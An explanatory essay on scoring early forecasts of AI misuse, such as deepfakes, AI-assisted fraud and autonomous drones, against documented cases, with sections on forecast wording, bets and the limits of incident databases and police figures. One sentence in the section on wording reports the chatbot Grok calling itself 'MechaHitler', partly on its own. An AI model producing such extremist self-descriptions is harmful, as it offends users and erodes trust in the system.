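# Scoring early forecasts of AI misuse against what actually happened

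## What was forecast between 2015 and 2020, and by whom

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI to harm people, organisations or societies, such as when a fraudster clones a voice or a militant lets software steer an armed drone. It does not include accidents or AI systems that misbehave on their own. Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers, police forces, think tanks and governments, mostly in the United States and Europe, published warnings that such misuse was coming. Few cases had been documented at the time, so the warnings were forecasts, and enough years have passed to score them.

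The best-known forecasts came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report of about 100 pages by 26 authors. It is called "the 2018 report" below.

### What AI could do at the time

Computers had become good at recognising pictures and were quickly becoming good at making them. On ImageNet, a standard test in which software sorts photographs into categories, the best systems went from about 70% correct to 98% in roughly five years, passing the human benchmark of 95%. Brundage and colleagues printed a row of synthetic faces from research papers of 2014 to 2017, which progress from crude images to one that could nearly pass for a photograph.

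Those faces were made with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One neural network (a program that learns from examples) produces fakes, a second judges how well they match real samples, and the first uses those judgements to improve. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018), a long article by two American law professors, collected the other demonstrations that worried people. Researchers at the University of Washington had altered video of Barack Obama so that he appeared to say things he had not said. Lyrebird, a startup, had posted audio clips that imitated Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton praising its technology.

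The technology spread beyond the laboratory in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted a tool that put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The word "deepfake" came from this episode and came to mean any realistic forgery of a real person's face or voice. A desktop program called FakeApp soon let amateurs make the same kind of video. A New York Times reporter tried it with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, and he needed help from someone with experience to make a good one. His experience suggests that in early 2018 anyone could use the technology for free, but using it well still took a lot of work.

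Text generation lagged behind. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests and persuaded many recipients to click on a link. Brundage and colleagues thought that even simple machine text could fool people, particularly on subjects such as entertainment. But OpenAI did not announce GPT-2, a language model that could write a passable passage on most subjects, until February 2019, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. Forecasters who warned of automated email fraud in 2017 or 2018 were therefore extrapolating from machine-written tweets.

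Drones were widespread, and most had a human pilot. Owners had registered more than 670,000 with the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2016 and 2017, and the Islamic State and Hamas had already carried out attacks using drones with no autonomy. Brundage and colleagues noted that robotics research had moved much more slowly than image recognition.

Hacking looked similar. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves, and the winner then did poorly against human experts. Security researchers had trained software to disguise malicious files from virus scanners. Nobody had publicly documented a criminal or a state doing so, but *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cautioned that investigators often cannot tell from the outside whether an attacker used AI, human labour or simple automation, which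 matters for any later scoring.

### Why people began to warn

The core worry was how fast such tools would spread. AI researchers published nearly everything, often with the code, and others reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Chesney and Citron argued that a dangerous technology spreads slowly only if it needs something scarce and physical, as a nuclear weapon needs plutonium. Deepfakes need knowledge and data instead, so the two concluded that no safeguard would keep the technology in responsible hands for long.

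Three years earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) made the same argument about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. It argued that such weapons need no rare raw materials, so once a major power built them, everyone would have them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

This argument is about supply and leaves out demand, since an attacker also has to prefer the AI version to a simpler one. *Deep Fakes* opens with an example from 2018, when someone circulated a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. (She had torn up a shooting target.) The fake was poor and journalists debunked it quickly, but many people believed it anyway. The two lawyers saw this as a sign of much worse to come. It can equally be read as a sign that propagandists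 had little need of better forgeries, and Brundage and colleagues conceded in passing that propaganda works without AI. Much of the disagreement between alarmed and sceptical forecasters is about whether attackers would want AI when simpler methods already worked.

### The kinds of forecast and what their authors committed to

The warnings came in several forms, and a forecaster can be wrong in a different way in each.

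A scenario list is the loosest kind of forecast. It describes attacks its writers find plausible but gives no probabilities, so if an attack never happens, they can reply that they only called it plausible. But their selection implies that readers should worry about these attacks more than others, so a serious misuse missing from the list counts against them.

At a University College London workshop in February 2019, academics, officials and company staff rated AI-enabled crimes against one another. The university announced the outcome in *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). A ranking commits the experts only to an order, so it can be badly wrong even if every crime on the list takes place.

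In *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Coats (2019) gave the Senate the agencies' joint view as Director of National Intelligence. He said adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" or similar technology in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. Democracy Digest reprinted the sentence in *Intell chiefs warn of ‘coming ideological battle’ with resurgent authoritarians*. The Daily Beast's *Threat Assessment Report* (2019) quoted a stronger phrase, "almost certainly", about online influence operations in general around the 2020 elections. The agencies' own analytic standard defines "probably" as a 55 to 80% chance and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99%, so these forecasts can be scored. The deepfake forecast covers only attempts, so a single failed attempt would make it true.

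In 2015, the signatories of an open letter used forecasts to support their call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for such a ban, counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people among them by mid-January 2016. Their dated forecast was about engineering: deploying such weapons would be feasible, though perhaps not legal, "within years, not decades". They also made a more frightening forecast, that it was only a matter of time before the weapons reached the black market and terrorists, but gave no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

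Expert testimony often contains no forecast. Doermann (2019), in *Statement For The Record Of Dr. David Doermann*, told the House intelligence committee that within a few years tools for altering pictures by hand had given way to tools that create images and video automatically. This describes a capability, and any prediction is the listener's inference.

Surveys and bets, by contrast, come with a date. In a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues cited that figure and wrote that they knew of no publicly documented case of such use. In 2018 a few researchers bet on whether a political deepfake would spread widely before that year's US midterm elections.

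Researchers also built attacks to show that they work, as IBM researchers did with DeepLocker, malicious software that stays unreadable until it reaches its intended victim. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but doesn't show whether criminals will use it. The most careful document of the period on this point is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol, with input from a workshop in March 2020. The report covers misuses with documented cases or research in one part and those without any evidence yet in another. It also separates criminals who use AI as a tool from criminals who attack somebody else's AI system, two groups that many other writers did not distinguish.

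### How the 2018 report was made

The report began as a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017 under the title "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it, and their two institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The discussion followed Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but not say who said it.

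The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, in which the speakers concentrated on risks they thought others had neglected. In the afternoon, small groups discussed security domains and scenarios, then possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day and agreed that the field needed a research agenda. They voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, but not on how likely the attacks were. Brundage, Avin and others drafted a report from the notes and further research, and sent it to all the attendees and to additional specialists. They published it a year after the workshop. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted authors from 14 institutions.

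Of the 36 listed participants, 16 became authors. Ten more authors joined later, including two from the security firm Endgame. Most of the participants worked at universities, at institutes concerned with the long-term risks of AI, or at technology companies such as Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was listed as affiliated with a police force, bank or victims' organisation, although the organisers had wanted law enforcement to attend. People who handle fraud complaints or sexual abuse cases would probably have proposed other scenarios. The 26 authors warned that participants did not necessarily endorse every finding, and that the authors themselves still disagreed on many points.

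**Scope.** The authors admitted only technologies that were already available, at least as early research demonstrations, or plausible within the next five years, and they concentrated on machine learning. Within that limit they considered cases where a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, in order to undermine the security of someone else. They left out:

- unintended harm, such as algorithmic bias and the accidents that AI safety researchers study;
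- indirect effects, such as mass unemployment;
- dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as rivals who cut corners on safety, or a conflict that spirals because autonomous weapons act too fast.

They called these dangers real and urgent but beyond the scope of the document.

The five-year limit runs to the end of February 2023, but read strictly it applies to the technology, not to the attacks. A scenario could become feasible in 2022 and happen in 2025 without contradicting the report. The report departs from this strict reading in its closing analysis, which describes a "medium term", five or more years away, as the period after which malicious applications of AI are widely used and defended against. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), by a co-author, also summarises the report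 as assessing how criminals, terrorists and rogue states could misuse AI "over the next five years". A reader in 2018 would have taken it that way too. So it is fair to ask what had happened by February 2023, and to look again later.

### The three general predictions

Before describing particular scenarios, Brundage and colleagues made three general predictions about attacks, which they derived from several properties of AI. AI can serve good and bad ends. It is efficient, meaning cheaper or faster than a person at a given task, and scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies get more of the task done. It can outperform people, it puts distance between an attacker and a victim, and it spreads quickly. It also has weaknesses of its own, such as misreading images that look normal to a person.

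*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) forecast that AI would expand existing threats. If a machine does work that used to need skilled labour, more people can carry out an attack, attackers can repeat it more often, and more victims become worth targeting. The paper's main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches one person and writes a fraudulent message for them. If AI did the research and writing, the attacker would not even need to speak the victim's language. The paper added that people may be readier to attack when they expect to stay anonymous and never see the victim.

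Some new threats come from AI abilities that people lack. Hardly anyone can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of humans could choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. Other new threats come from AI's weaknesses. An altered stop sign might mislead a self-driving car, and an attacker who took over a server that controls many robots could make them all fail at once.

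"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) forecast that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Criminals have always had to choose between sending a generic message to millions of people, almost all of whom ignore it, and a carefully tailored message to a few. If AI makes tailoring easier, they can send convincing messages to more people, so the average attack becomes more effective even if the attackers are no more skilled.

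Some of these predictions could fail more easily than others. In 2018 it was already very likely that AI would widen some existing threat somewhere, since criminals adopt most general-purpose tools sooner or later, and the paper itself compared AI with electricity, software and computer networks. The claims about how the character of attacks would change could more easily turn out wrong. Investigators might find that most AI-assisted fraud is crude and untargeted, or that they can trace it as easily as before. All three predictions also carry a condition, "absent the development of adequate defenses". That is sensible in a document meant to prompt defences, but if a predicted attack never came, either the forecast was mistaken or the warning worked, and the outcome alone will not show which.

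### The scenarios and their disclaimer

Nineteen scenarios follow the general predictions, eight in digital security, five in physical security and six in political security. They range from automated social engineering to drone swarms to fabricated video of state leaders. Four short stories accompany them. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. In another, a criminal gang uses ransomware to force tens of millions of people to pay. The stories are only illustrations, so their plots should not be scored, but the scenarios can be.

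*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* says its scenarios "are not intended to be definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and criminals would certainly invent things nobody had foreseen. The paper also says that some of its 19 scenarios were already occurring in limited form, so a later case of one of those is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

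The disclaimer rules out treating each scenario as a confident prediction and marking the authors down for every one that failed. The list can still be checked, because the report's subtitle begins with "Forecasting" and its authors used the list to ask policymakers and researchers to change what they did. Elsewhere they were less cautious, writing that they expected cybercriminals and states to follow the security researchers' experiments, and attempts at malicious use to grow along with the use of AI in society. A hit rate for the 19 scenarios therefore measures how good the list was as a guide to where to look, which is how most readers used it.

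### The other forecasts, and the sceptics

Greg Allen, a co-author of the 2018 report, had published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* with Taniel Chan in 2017. Brundage and colleagues described it as covering similar ground with more attention to the United States. By 2020, forecasts had become more cautious. Tim Hwang, who had attended the Oxford workshop while at Google, wrote *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment examined deepfakes in finance. CSET also published *Automating Cyber Attacks: Hype and Reality*.

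Outright sceptics are harder to find in print, and they seldom attach dates to their doubts. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a US Congressional Research Service briefing with the same title as Allen and Chan's study, reported that a few analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on combat, while more expected at least an evolutionary effect and perhaps a revolutionary one. Combat only partly overlaps with misuse, so these views are mainly relevant to the drone forecasts.

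The warnings themselves contain more useful doubts. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol wrote in 2020 that the use of AI to improve malicious software was "still in its infancy", with most attacks still theoretical. Brundage and colleagues judged in 2018 that recording and authentication technology still had an edge over forgery. Both statements described the present, but a reader who relied on them would have expected little trouble soon. A forecast of "minimal impact" can be as wrong as a forecast of "revolutionary" change, so sceptics deserve the same scoring as the people who raised the alarm.

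| Date | Document | Kind | What its authors expected, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute, open letter | Open letter | Autonomous weapons feasible within years; terrorists get them eventually |
| 2017 | Allen and Chan, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* | Policy study | AI matters for US national security, misuse included |
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | Scenario list | 19 scenarios, with technology plausible within five years |
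| April 2018 | Congressional Research Service | Summary of opinion | A few analysts expect minimal impact on combat, more expect a large one; no date |
| July 2018 | Chesney and Citron | Legal analysis | Deepfake tools spread fast and harm individuals, elections and trust, "sooner rather than later" |
| January 2019 | Coats | Intelligence assessment | Adversaries "probably" attempt deepfakes in influence campaigns; no date |
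| February 2019, published August 2020 | UCL workshop (University College London) | Expert ranking | Deepfakes are the most serious AI-enabled crime; up to 15 years ahead |
| 2020 | Hwang, *Deepfakes* | Threat assessment | How serious a threat deepfakes pose in disinformation |
| 2020 | Bateman, on deepfakes in finance | Threat scenarios | How forged media could harm people, companies and markets |
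| 2020 | CSET, *Automating Cyber Attacks* | Technical assessment | Which stages of hacking machine learning could change |
| 2020 | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Documented cases and scenarios | Undocumented misuses become real in the "not-too-distant future" |

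## Turning a warning into a statement that can be checked

Most of these warnings can't be scored as written. Benson's *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election*, an article in the online magazine Inverse, opens with a scenario in which a fake video of the Democratic candidate goes viral the day before the vote and gets Donald Trump re-elected. Benson added that he wasn't saying this would happen, only that it was "within the realm of possibility", so no election result could have proved him wrong. To score a warning that uses "could" or "may", someone first has to rewrite it as a statement that might turn out false.

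In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts to learn how far ahead people can predict, and found many too vague to judge. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to check because "wide" is undefined. Judged by the growth of the internet, it came true in one decade if "wide" means thousands of people and in a later one if it means billions.

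### Six steps

1. Find the claim. Start from the forecaster's own words, and if a sentence predicts several things, write a separate statement for each.
2. Name the actor and the act. "Terrorists could exploit AI" might become "an armed group that is not a state attacks people with a drone that chooses its own targets".
3. Set a threshold: how many cases, views, victims or dollars are enough.
4. Fix the horizon, meaning the date by which the thing must have happened.
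5. Name the source that will settle the matter, such as a court record or a police statistic. Muehlhauser came across a forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. It was precise enough, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year, so the checkers had to guess.
6. Record the hedges. Copy every "may" and "perhaps eventually" next to the new statement, so that readers can see how much confidence the scorer has added.

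Even careful wording leaves some cases open. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that AI systems in use that year would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A footnote limited this to incidents that users had not provoked. The chatbot Grok then started calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes it as unclear how far this should count. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on settling forecasts, compares the choice of how strict the rules should be to accounting, where some systems list what is forbidden and others state principles and leave room for judgement. In practice every system mixes the two. Scorers therefore need fixed criteria, and should also explain how they decided cases the criteria didn't cover.

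### When the forecaster gave no date or probability

Some forecasts give more than one time frame. Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to technology plausible within five years, but the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, was about "the coming decade", and in it a co-author spoke of "the next five to ten years". The five-year period ended in February 2023, and the ten-year period runs to February 2028. It is best to check such forecasts at fixed dates and give a result for each date, here the end of February 2023 and December 2026.

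An essay in Diálogo Político (2025) called the warnings about AI in the 2024 elections "overblown or at least premature". A second look also separates these two criticisms, which people often confuse, because a premature warning is wrong only about the date.

If a forecast has no deadline, as with the 2015 open letter's prediction that terrorists would get autonomous weapons, scorers can mark it "happened by this date" or "not yet", but never "false". They are tempted to supply the missing date. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) describes an attempt to have a language model extract predictions from a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The model dated a passage about Chinese propaganda to 2030, though Kokotajlo had put it under 2024.

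Missing probabilities are harder to repair. A few forecasts, such as those of the US intelligence agencies, use wording with a published probability range. For the rest, the scorer should leave the probability blank. Muehlhauser pointed out that if half of someone's predictions come true, the result is good if they were 50% confident in each and bad if they were 90% confident. Some researchers infer probabilities from a forecaster's wording, but he wanted to see more validation before relying on that. So a scenario list without probabilities can be scored for how many of its items happened, but not for overconfidence.

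### Capability, adoption and harm

A typical deepfake warning contains three predictions: software will make convincing fakes, propagandists will use it, and voters will be worse off. Each has to be checked separately, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. An essay in The New Atlantis describes a "critical disconnect" between what is possible in the laboratory and what happens in the field, and gives deepfakes as its example. Adoption does not automatically lead to harm either. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with a professional actor and showed them to volunteers, who found them about as believable as false claims in text or audio. If this holds outside the experiment, many propagandists could switch to deepfakes and fool no more people than before.

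A five-stage scale separates these predictions. Stage 1 tests forecasts about capability, stages 2 and 3 test forecasts about adoption, and stage 4 tests forecasts about harm.

- Stage 0: nobody has done it, even as an experiment. Human pilots flew the Islamic State's drones, so those attacks, deadly as they were, leave the scenario of an autonomous attack at stage 0.
- Stage 1: only researchers have done it. ZeroFox's machine-written tweets belong here even though real Twitter users clicked on the links, because the senders were security researchers who meant no harm.
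- Stage 2: someone has documented a first malicious case. For deepfakes in fraud and extortion, Bateman dated the first public cases to the months before his 2020 report. A harder case is a fake video of Ron DeSantis leaving the presidential race, the subject of a fact-check that Poynter (2023) carried. The YouTube channel that posted it clearly labelled it a fake, and the label disappeared as the video spread on Twitter and TikTok. Unless there is evidence that somebody dropped the label in order to deceive, this does not reach stage 2.
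- Stage 3: the misuse is routine, with at least three unrelated attackers documented within a year. In DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), researchers counted eighteen posts on X that shared one fake video of Mark Carney. However many accounts shared it, this was one fake and counts once.
- Stage 4: an official or scholarly source has counted harm at scale. BitMind (2026), a company in the deepfake-detection business, put North American losses at more than $200 million for the first quarter of 2025. The sum is large enough, but a vendor's figure does not settle the question.

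### How much AI contributed

The stages don't show whether AI mattered to the attack, so each case also gets a grade. AI was decisive if the attack could not have happened without it, cost-saving if it made the attack cheaper or faster, and incidental if it made little difference.

Whether AI was decisive or only cost-saving depends on what the victim would have believed without it. *Doubling down on denialism*, an issue of the online-deception newsletter Indicator, mentions a Singapore firm that lost $494,000 (later recovered) because of a live video call with a deepfake. AI was decisive if the staff paid only because they saw a face they knew. But criminals have long posed as the boss by email, and if an email would have worked here too, AI only made the fraud easier. When the evidence doesn't show which is true, cost-saving is the safer grade because it is the lower one.

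It is just as hard to separate cost-saving uses from incidental ones. Resemble AI's *The deepfake watchlist* (2026) relays a CTV News report about an 86-year-old woman in Ontario who lost more than $900,000 in a cryptocurrency scam that began with a Facebook advertisement showing a fake Carney. The fake was cost-saving at most, because the advertisement only drew her in, and the scammers could have used a photograph and an invented quotation instead.

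A forecast cannot be graded against an attack when outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers used AI. For example, Russian hackers sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. Brundage and colleagues, who cite the case, thought it had probably taken a lot of work and could have gone further with automation, "assuming it was not involved already". Such a case should not move any scenario up a stage until someone shows that the attackers used AI.

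### A bet with good terms

In June 2018 two people close to the 2018 report made a bet that already had most of the parts a checkable statement needs. Rebecca Crootof, a Yale law researcher who co-wrote the report, bet against Tim Hwang. According to Wired's account, quoted in Political Wire (2018), Crootof would win if a deepfake video "roiled" an election campaign anywhere in the world before the end of 2018 and passed 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Nobody can measure whether a campaign has been roiled, so the view count stood in for it.

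The argument for her side is in the report she co-wrote. Good video footage usually settles arguments about what happened, and AI could make it easier to fake footage of politicians "saying appalling (fake) things". Elections in any country also counted, which improved her chances.

Hwang gave his reasons that December in an essay for the magazine Undark, *How worried should we be about deepfakes* (2018). He argued that propagandists want to spread as much disinformation as they can for as little money as possible, and that deepfakes needed data, computing power and expertise but offered little that Photoshop did not. As an example of a simpler method, he cited a video the White House had just shared, which had been sped up to make it look as if the CNN reporter Jim Acosta had assaulted an intern. Hwang also expected detection tools to improve, and thought that heavy press coverage had made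 the public wary.

He appears to have won. He wrote that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterms, and InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* likewise reported no credible evidence that they had affected the result. The bet also covered other countries, where the evidence is thinner. Mind Matters (2019) quoted Russell Brandom of The Verge, who listed disinformation campaigns from France to Sri Lanka and Myanmar and concluded that deepfakes hadn't caught on. The closest thing to a late surprise came from Gabon, where the government released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) recounts the episode, which became an example of people doubting footage that may well have been real. The video would not have won Crootof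 the bet, because it was a holiday address rather than part of an election campaign and nobody had shown it to be a deepfake.

A lower threshold would not have helped her, because there was no near miss in 2018. Two more years would not have made much difference either, at least in the United States. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reported AI harms, deepfakes were not realistic or accessible enough for political disinformation in the 2018, 2020 or 2022 elections. Changing "deepfake" to "doctored video" would have mattered much more, because crude edits like the Acosta clip would then have counted.

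For later cases, small changes in the statement's wording decide the outcome. One post with the fake Carney video drew about 2.4 million views on X and another about 1.5 million, so the video passes a threshold of 3 million only if the scorer adds the posts together. Both appeared a few days after the Canadian election, so the video doesn't count if the statement requires disruption of a campaign. If the statement requires two million views before any correction, a scorer would also need to know when corrections were added, since users frequently attached them to such posts. That condition is hard to meet because fact-checkers often expose political deepfakes within minutes, according to Techlicious.

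Manifold's *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, a prediction market question about the 2024 US presidential campaign, used different criteria. The fake had to reach 100,000 voters, and many of them had to believe it even after a conclusive debunking. A commenter noted that robocalls with a cloned Joe Biden voice had reached up to 25,000 voters, a quarter of the threshold. The robocalls would also have failed Crootof's terms because they were audio.

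### A scenario without terms

One of the 19 scenarios in the 2018 report is headed "Fake news reports with realistic fabricated video and audio". It describes highly realistic videos of state leaders "seeming to make inflammatory comments they never actually made". The wording gives no deadline, number or culprit, and doesn't require anyone to publish the video. An advertising agency met this description in 2020 by making deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un for RepresentUS, an anti-corruption group, with a tagline saying the footage wasn't real (Fortune 2020). That was a public service campaign, so a checkable version of the scenario has to include an intention to deceive.

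Writing both a strict and a lenient version of the statement is useful because it tests whether different readings of the forecast give the same answer. Muehlhauser noted that even a vague forecast can be judged uncontroversially when every reasonable reading does.

| | The bet | Scenario, strict form | Scenario, lenient form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone | Someone who means to deceive | Someone who means to deceive |
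| Act | A deepfake video disturbs an election campaign | A realistic deepfake video shows a serving head of state or government making an inflammatory remark | A deepfake video or recording has a national leader saying something damaging |
| Threshold | More than 2 million views before debunking | More than 2 million views before debunking | One documented case |
| Deadline | End of 2018 | End of February 2023 | End of February 2023 |
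| What settles it | View counts and a published debunking | View counts and a published debunking | Reports by two established news organisations |
| Hedges | None | "Not intended to be definitive forecasts" | "Not intended to be definitive forecasts" |

The two forms give different answers. *Real-World Application*, a student page on political deepfakes, lists among its references March 2022 reports by NPR and the BBC on a fake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. The video meets the lenient form, eleven months before the deadline. Showing that it meets the strict form would require a count of views before the debunking, and a call to surrender is hardly "inflammatory" in the ordinary sense. The entry for this scenario should therefore be "yes on a lenient reading, not shown on a strict one", and a scorer who reports only one of these should tell readers so.

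### Where scorers go wrong

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was always clear, affects scoring mainly through the criteria. The lenient form above has the word "damaging" where Brundage and colleagues wrote "inflammatory", and anyone who makes that change after March 2022 knows which video it will count. The strict form is better protected because its threshold of 2 million views comes from a bet made in June 2018, when neither side knew the outcome. The best defence when scoring old forecasts is to use thresholds from the period. For forecasts still open, another defence is to write down in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does in grading a well-known essay on the future of AI.

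Hindsight also affects which forecasts people choose to score. Muehlhauser complained that optimists about long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while pessimists list a few that failed badly. When Dan Luu compared the methods of futurists, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid cherry-picking. Scoring all 19 scenarios also guards against this. Marking what was already true at publication helps too, as the AI Futures Project did when it called one of its own correct predictions "an easy one".

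Another common mistake is to merge several claims into one. The language model that extracted Kokotajlo's predictions combined the size of a future AI system, its cost and its training time in a single statement, which is hard to score if only the cost was right. The 2018 report's scenario on automated social engineering contains at least four claims: that software writes tailored messages, that it copies the style of the victim's real contacts, that chatbots win people's trust over long conversations, and that "perhaps eventually" a machine poses as another person on a video call. Somebody who treats these as one claim can mark the scenario correct because of a single tailored email, or wrong because nobody has found a fake video call.

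Scorers also give forecasters credit for events in which AI hardly mattered. The Acosta clip misled people in the way that writers on deepfakes had feared, but its maker only had to speed up the footage. The clip supports Hwang's argument that propagandists would stick to simple tools.

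## Finding out what happened and how far the records can be trusted

Scoring a checkable forecast means comparing it with what happened, but nobody keeps a complete list of the frauds, hacks and propaganda that involved AI. Scorers have to piece together a record from news archives, police figures, company reports, court files and surveys. Each source misses some cases and wrongly includes others, so some overcount overall and others undercount.

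### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database was built partly from Google searches, with its compilers reading the promising links on the first three pages of results. People now submit reports, and editors decide which ones qualify. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and a source that supports the essentials. It also requires that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without AI. Laboratory demonstrations and general statistics usually don't qualify, so the database can't be relied on to include misuses that only researchers have tried.

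Editors record allegations without investigating them. Atherton and McGregor expect the collection to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and anything reported in English. Entries also vary greatly in scope. In the AI Incident Database, one entry covers a single TikTok account featuring a deepfake of an invented niece of Marine Le Pen, and another covers manipulated media in the 2024 elections generally. Editors may also list a campaign and one event within it as separate entries.

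The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, relies on software to sort events. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out events in which AI did harm or plausibly could have. An event can enter the monitor even if nobody was hurt. Articles published more than four days after an event will probably be recorded as a separate event, so a scandal that unfolds slowly can be counted several times.

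The OECD also changed its method in November 2024. The older software, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, scored how negative the first five sentences of an article sounded. The OECD is relabelling the old entries, but until it finishes, any difference in a graph before and after that date may partly reflect the change in method.

In June 2025 the monitor added an entry, OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025). It records the publication of a study by two universities and the security company Barracuda. The study's headline figure of 51% was for spam, not for malicious email in general, as Columbia Engineering reported. The entry adds one to the monitor's total, as a single fake video does, even though the finding concerns bulk email on a huge scale.

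The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database at Purdue University is a specialised source for election fakes. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how the team built it. They start from news stories about prominent deepfakes and follow links to others, mostly in English and about the United States. They left out audio at first, which would have excluded the robocalls with Joe Biden's cloned voice. In other respects the collection is too broad for scoring misuse, because it includes crude edits and satire. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, published by Tech Policy Press, analysed its contents and found that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive. Coders note whether the person who shared a fake presented it as real, so a scorer can filter the entries instead of using the raw total.

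### Police figures

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI. They accounted for 2.2% of complaints (22,364 of 1,008,597) and 4.3% of losses ($893 million of $20.9 billion).

A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not there is evidence that the criminal used any. The count would therefore include a complaint about a sham fund that advertised AI trading, even if the fraudsters used no AI, but miss one from somebody who sent money to a cloned voice without realizing it was cloned. The count can be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

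The FBI thinks its figure for AI-related complaints is too low. Investment frauds with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, while all investment frauds cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes this gap to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. The breakdown by type of crime is also puzzling, because it adds up to only 13,496 complaints, fewer than the total, although each complaint has just one crime type.

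European police rely more on description. The introduction to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) counts more than 120 ransomware brands active in 2025, but on AI it says things like fraudsters "can now personalise social engineering techniques", which a scorer cannot turn into a number of cases. Europol also admits to gaps in what it knows, because criminals use encrypted messaging and internet companies have often deleted the data by the time investigators ask for it.

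*The Changing Landscape of Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a summary of Europol's previous year's assessment by the Cypriot university NUP, lists private companies among the assessment's sources, along with member states and Europol's own operations. If a police assessment gives the same estimate as a security company, it may be repeating the company's figure rather than independently confirming it.

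### AI developers and security companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. The reports include a case when a company notices a suspicious account, investigates and decides to publicise it. The company can see what the user asked the model to do, which police and journalists usually can't, so these reports are among the best evidence that an attacker used AI at all. They are much weaker evidence of what happened afterwards, because the company seldom hears from the victims.

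Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. A criminal who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer leaves no trace with any developer, so the reports understate the number of cases. They could exaggerate or understate how serious a case was. A developer wants to seem vigilant and may not mind its model seeming powerful, but it also has reason to stress that the attacker could have managed without the model. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that documents of this kind can be authoritative about what an institution did "while remaining self-protective about responsibility".

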